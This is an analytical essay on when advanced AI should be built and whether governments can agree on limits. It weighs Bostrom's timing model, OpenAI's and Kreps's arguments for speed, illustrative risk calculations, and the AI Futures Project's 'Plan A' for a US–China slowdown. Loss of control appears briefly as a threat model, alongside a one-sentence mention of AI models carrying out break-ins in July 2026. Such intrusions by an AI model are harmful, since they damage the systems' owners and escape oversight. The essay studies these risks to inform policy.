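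The two largest changes since 2019 have had opposite effects on the prospects for an agreement. In 2019 Tyre was fairly confident that DeepMind would be the developer if AGI arrived within a year, so very few parties would have had to sign, but hardly anyone in government saw a reason for an agreement. Many leaders now see a reason, but far more developers would have to agree. The best time would have been when there were few developers and the danger was obvious, but those two conditions have never occurred together.

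Tyre's list omits a factor raised in a later reply. If people's general ability to coordinate is breaking down, agreement on AGI will get harder along with everything else. The record of votes, treaties and withdrawals supports a narrower version of this worry, because Washington's willingness to cooperate has fallen much further than most other states' ability to do so.

Tyre's question also involves two dates, when governments agree and when somebody builds AGI. Governments could agree early even if developers build AGI late, but the case for haste treats the two dates as one.

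### Build while few can

OpenAI once based part of its strategy on the belief that agreement would get harder. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and then improved slowly, partly because shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination". The essay also said that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical junctures, and that the most advanced might agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

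*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a reconstruction by two outsiders of the argument for building advanced AI soon, though neither was fully persuaded by it. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. When they wrote, there were only a handful of frontier laboratories, all Western, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Training took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. According to the argument, delay would give others time to catch up and could create a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that lets developers leap ahead once they resume.

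Finally, they argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves. One reader guessed that a six-month pause now would lose about three months later, since hardware would keep improving during the pause. Another thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research as time beforehand. On those guesses, if a month before takeoff counts as one unit, the pause gains 6 units and loses 3 × 10, or 30. The pause would be worthwhile only if late months were worth less than twice as much as early ones. The answer depends almost entirely on these two guesses.

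Several of the premises have since failed. Western developers are no longer alone at the frontier, and the early leaders have not stayed as cautious as the argument required. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers once had months with some models, but by 2025 they typically had between a few days and a few weeks.

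Moving fast did not keep the number of competitors small either. One of the people who answered Tyre had predicted that demonstrations of powerful AI would draw many more actors into the race, including governments, and fast progress produced such demonstrations. This removes the main reason to expect OpenAI's strategy to work a second time, though it doesn't prove that the strategy backfired, because we can't know what would have happened at a slower pace.

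Frontier training still requires a lot of compute, so there are few enough serious competitors to bargain with. OpenAI's plan also called for the frontrunners to slow down together near the end. The offers that company heads made in 2026 are the closest to this so far.

### Whether a quick race would settle uncertainty

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to build advanced AI sooner. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, assume the worst, and may strike first rather than fall behind. A faster race that rivals could observe would shorten this period. She also expects that AGI could help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a new sanction, and so avoid wars caused by misunderstanding.

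Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, in which case doubling the speed of development could remove about ten years of dangerous uncertainty. If AGI is two years away, doubling the speed removes only one year, and safety researchers still lose half their remaining time. Brundage, replying in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Amodei's report that AI has started to speed up its own development fits Brundage's forecast much better than Kreps's.

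Her main historical example also fits her case poorly. She attributes the crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to American and Soviet uncertainty about each other. But that uncertainty continued even though the United States had nuclear weapons throughout those years and the Soviet Union had them from 1949. The two governments later reduced it with a hotline, outside monitoring and, eventually, inspections.

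Kreps's argument depends mostly on transparency. She assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of training runs, even if the models stay secret. She accepts that disclosure is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may fall behind. The collection's editors therefore ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. It probably does in a more hostile world, so a government that followed her advice could end up in a faster race without the transparency that was supposed to make it safe.

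### The price of waiting

The usual argument for building advanced AI later is that researchers need time to make it safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long a delay is justified, given that about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that is otherwise fatal.

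The main calculation counts only people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

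That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, the best wait in Bostrom's simplest model is

wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of an immediate launch, *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting has no benefit. The table shows results from the formula.

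| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| **20%** | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| **50%** | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In the middle cell, research cuts the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in the first year, a gain of 2 percentage points. In the same year, 2.5 per cent of people die who would have had an 80 per cent chance of a long life, which is a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss are about equal from the start, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. The same is true when research barely reduces the risk, because there is little to gain by waiting, and when research reduces it very quickly, because a short wait is enough.

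A fuller version of Bostrom's argument separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can test the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore finds that the best pause is often a few months or a few years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be developed quickly and then released slowly.

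The results depend heavily on whose lives count. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people take them seriously. If their existence matters, the relevant risk in waiting is that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure) and a successful launch would eliminate it, using it in place of the death rate would lengthen the eight-month wait in the table to about 29 years. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set this kind of analysis aside for future work that "might never get done".

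Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse a substantial risk of being killed soon in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a risk for everyone without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's models include some risk aversion but do not account for consent. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic said the calculation had almost no relevance to policy but expected people to quote it in support of speed. Bostrom replied that the calculation was one component of a more complex view, not a position he would endorse overall.

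In these models, fragmentation affects how long to wait mainly through the death rate. A more dangerous world is a reason to wait less, because more people die during the delay. If the yearly chance of dying doubled to 5 per cent, the 9.4-year wait in the table would fall to 4.3 years. But for that to happen, an extra 2.5 per cent of humanity would have to die every year, not far below the share that died in the whole of the Second World War. Ordinary hostility between governments would raise the death rate much less, so it would change the wait very little.

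### When lost cooperation outweighs safety progress

A simpler calculation shows what a falling chance of agreement does to the timing. Let *q* be the chance that the leading countries have an effective agreement when someone builds AGI. Then

risk = *q* × (risk with agreement) + (1 − *q*) × (risk without)

All the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of agreement today is 30 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent with an agreement and 20 per cent without one. The overall risk is 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 20, or 15.5 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of agreement halves over the next five years.

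| When AGI is built | Chance of agreement | Risk with agreement | Risk without | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| **In five years, no safety progress** | 15% | 5% | 20% | 17.75% |
| **In five years, some safety progress** | 15% | 4% | 15% | 13.35% |
| **In five years, some progress but a fiercer race** | 15% | 4% | 18% | 15.9% |

If nothing else changes, waiting increases the risk by 2.25 percentage points. If research cuts the two risks to 4 and 15 per cent, waiting is better even though an agreement is half as likely. Declining cooperation is therefore a reason to build advanced AI sooner only if it adds more risk than safety research removes over the same period.

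Research would only have to cut both risks by about 13 per cent over the five years, or less than 3 per cent a year, to make up for the halved chance of agreement. Even if agreement became impossible, a cut of just under a quarter would be enough. If research cut the risks by 10 per cent a year, the rate in Bostrom's middle column, the risk without agreement would fall from 20 to about 12 per cent, and waiting would clearly be safer. However, nobody has measured the real rate.

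The last row shows how declining cooperation could favor building sooner. Hostility lowers the chance of agreement and also makes a race without agreement more dangerous, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Here, fiercer rivalry has undone more than half of the research gain in a world without agreement, and building now comes out slightly safer. Anyone who cites declining cooperation as a reason for speed has to show that both effects are large, and a falling number of treaties is at most evidence about *q*.

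### Agree now and build later

Advocates of a treaty share the worry that the chance to agree is closing, but they conclude that governments should agree soon and have developers wait to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues would forbid the creation of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think racing would be worse.

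An early agreement is likely to be easier in some respects, because the sites inspectors need to find are larger now than they will be later. People may also give up a distant benefit more readily than one that seems close, as one of the replies to Tyre suggested. The best-known recent version of the idea adds a date by which the agreement should have achieved its purpose.

*AI 2040*, published by the non-profit AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends rather than forecasts "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an uncontrolled race ends very badly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said in 80,000 Hours'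 *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that superintelligence is probably only a few years away.

The plan starts with chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the sequence:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.
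3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models there under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and use these systems under close guard to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

All companies pause training while the governments negotiate. Once training resumes, they have to share their algorithms and give others access to their models, but not the weights. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes an unusual safeguard against betrayal, in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's army could reach them. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own machines to keep the other from seizing them.

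On this account, China would agree because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The offer is fairer than the Baruch Plan because both sides would stop at the same time. But China would have less to gain from a tie if its laboratories caught up.

Alexander gives three reasons not to delay for much longer than a decade or two. Treaties collapse, as New START did, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran collapsed even sooner. Better chips and algorithms eventually let small, hidden sites train dangerous models. A party to the treaty could also secretly keep some chips from the start. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive.

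That estimate looks optimistic. Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier chips in the world, so 1.5 per cent would be roughly 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, over three times as many, although inspections inside each country would find some. If they were all in one place, 300,000 H100s could reach the looser of the two proposed training limits, 10²⁷ operations, in a little over three months. But they would draw about 300 megawatts, and a site that size would be very hard to hide from satellites. Anyone cheating would therefore have to scatter the chips, and the ten-year figure depends largely on how much that would slow the project.

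Fragmentation bears most directly on the choice between Plan A and Plan S, a full halt. According to Plan A, readers should prefer the halt if they think the deal would be stable and that stronger AI would add more danger than help. Readers who doubt the deal's stability should prefer Plan A, provided they think it is safe to use stronger AI in the research. Plan A predicts that even a well-run halt will collapse, plausibly within a decade or so, and start another race. Weaker cooperation is therefore a reason to make faster use of the time an agreement provides, but not a reason to skip the agreement.

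Plan A adds data centres during the deal to speed up safety research. If the deal broke down before anyone destroyed them, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that the build-up makes sense only if covert projects are a serious threat and both the checks and the mutual destruction of chips are reliable. That reliability would be hard to achieve for two governments that have not yet defined an AI incident.

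The political assumptions are weaker still. The scenario has the United States make only good decisions, while China behaves realistically. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project doubted that politicians would connect AI safety with China policy, and asked why a frightened American government would leave such systems in private hands. Semafor reported criticism from accelerationists, who want faster development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan more modestly, as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems. That basic deal could remain viable without the details about Mongolia.

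### Waiting for a crisis

Some people who think agreement is impossible today expect a disaster to change that, including Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House. Plan A also begins after a series of alarming AI releases. Alexander, borrowing from the economist Milton Friedman, argues that political change happens in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape what follows.

Having a plan ready takes little effort and makes sense on almost any view. But relying on the crisis to produce an agreement would work only if the disaster came before any irreversible loss of control and governments then responded by cooperating. If each of these had a 50 per cent chance, again for illustration, the chance of an agreement in time would be 25 per cent, lower than the 30 per cent in the example for trying now. If the chance of cooperation after the disaster were only 30 per cent,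 the chance of an agreement in time would fall to 15 per cent. Waiting is the better strategy only if a crisis is likely to come early and to make governments much more willing to agree.

A crisis can also push governments apart. Each may blame the other, or conclude that it needs stronger AI to defend itself. Bessent drew the second conclusion from cyberattacks. The break-ins by AI models in July 2026 were followed by a dialogue and a promised incident channel, but not by limits on development.

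Bostrom points out that people who call for a pause before any disaster may lose the public's trust if nobody listens and nothing terrible happens. He also warns that a pause that comes too early may make people less willing to accept a later one. These risks are a reason to time a full halt carefully. They are a weak argument against work on inspections or incident reports, which would still be useful if the danger turned out to be further off.

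### Who can choose the date

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls when AGI arrives, though all these arguments are framed as if someone could decide. A single developer can bring the date forward by working faster, but can delay it only until its rivals catch up. Bostrom estimates the leading company's current lead at a few months.

Delay by everyone therefore requires the same cooperation that is assumed to be declining. In the illustrative example, building in five years means that every leading developer waits five years. If they could arrange that, the chance of agreement would be much higher than 15 per cent. If they could not, the options in the lower rows of the table would not be available to anyone. A race would be hardest to postpone where coordination is weakest, which is also where it would be most dangerous.

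Delays can also come from causes that need no agreement, such as a chip shortage, a technical obstacle or export controls. The example applies best to these delays. A government deciding whether to relax a chip restriction can weigh how much the extra time would help safety research against how much cooperation would be lost in the meantime.

A developer who hurries because the chance of agreement is falling may reduce that chance further. The 30 per cent chance in the first row depends on negotiators having time to reach an agreement, and Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. If a rush to build AGI cut the chance to 10 per cent, the overall risk would be 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 20, or 18.5 per cent, the highest in any version of the example.

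Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, two of the people best placed to slow down, discussed this problem at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis saw about an even chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could prepare, but said it would require coordination. Amodei expected such systems perhaps within one or two years, but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

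The chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told Amodei that he could just slow down. He answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. The heads of two leading laboratories each wanted more time, and each said they could not take it because of what others were doing. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would say this, but so would players in a stag hunt who had never tested whether the others would join them.

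In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) suspects that leaders have hardly tried to coordinate. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI could be extremely dangerous, and Grace asks whether these four, with their wealth, talent and connections, really couldn't arrange a mutual pause, or work out how to police it, if they wanted one. Grace also asks whether they really have no way to reach China's leader, or nothing he wants.

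Events since April support Grace's view of the American companies. The quick support for Amodei's September essay, and the White House accord that followed, suggest that bringing rivals together is much easier than talk of an unstoppable race implies. These events don't show that the companies would accept a limit on their speed.

The argument is weaker on China. A chief executive can call officials in Beijing but cannot lift export controls, promise that the next president will keep a bargain or let Chinese inspectors into other companies' data centres. Grace is right, however, that untested pessimism is poor evidence. In Fearon's theory, one reason rivals might not bother to bargain is that they expect no agreement to hold, but they can be wrong. A specific proposal would help to show whether they are. None of the company heads has yet named a pace they would keep if the others did too.
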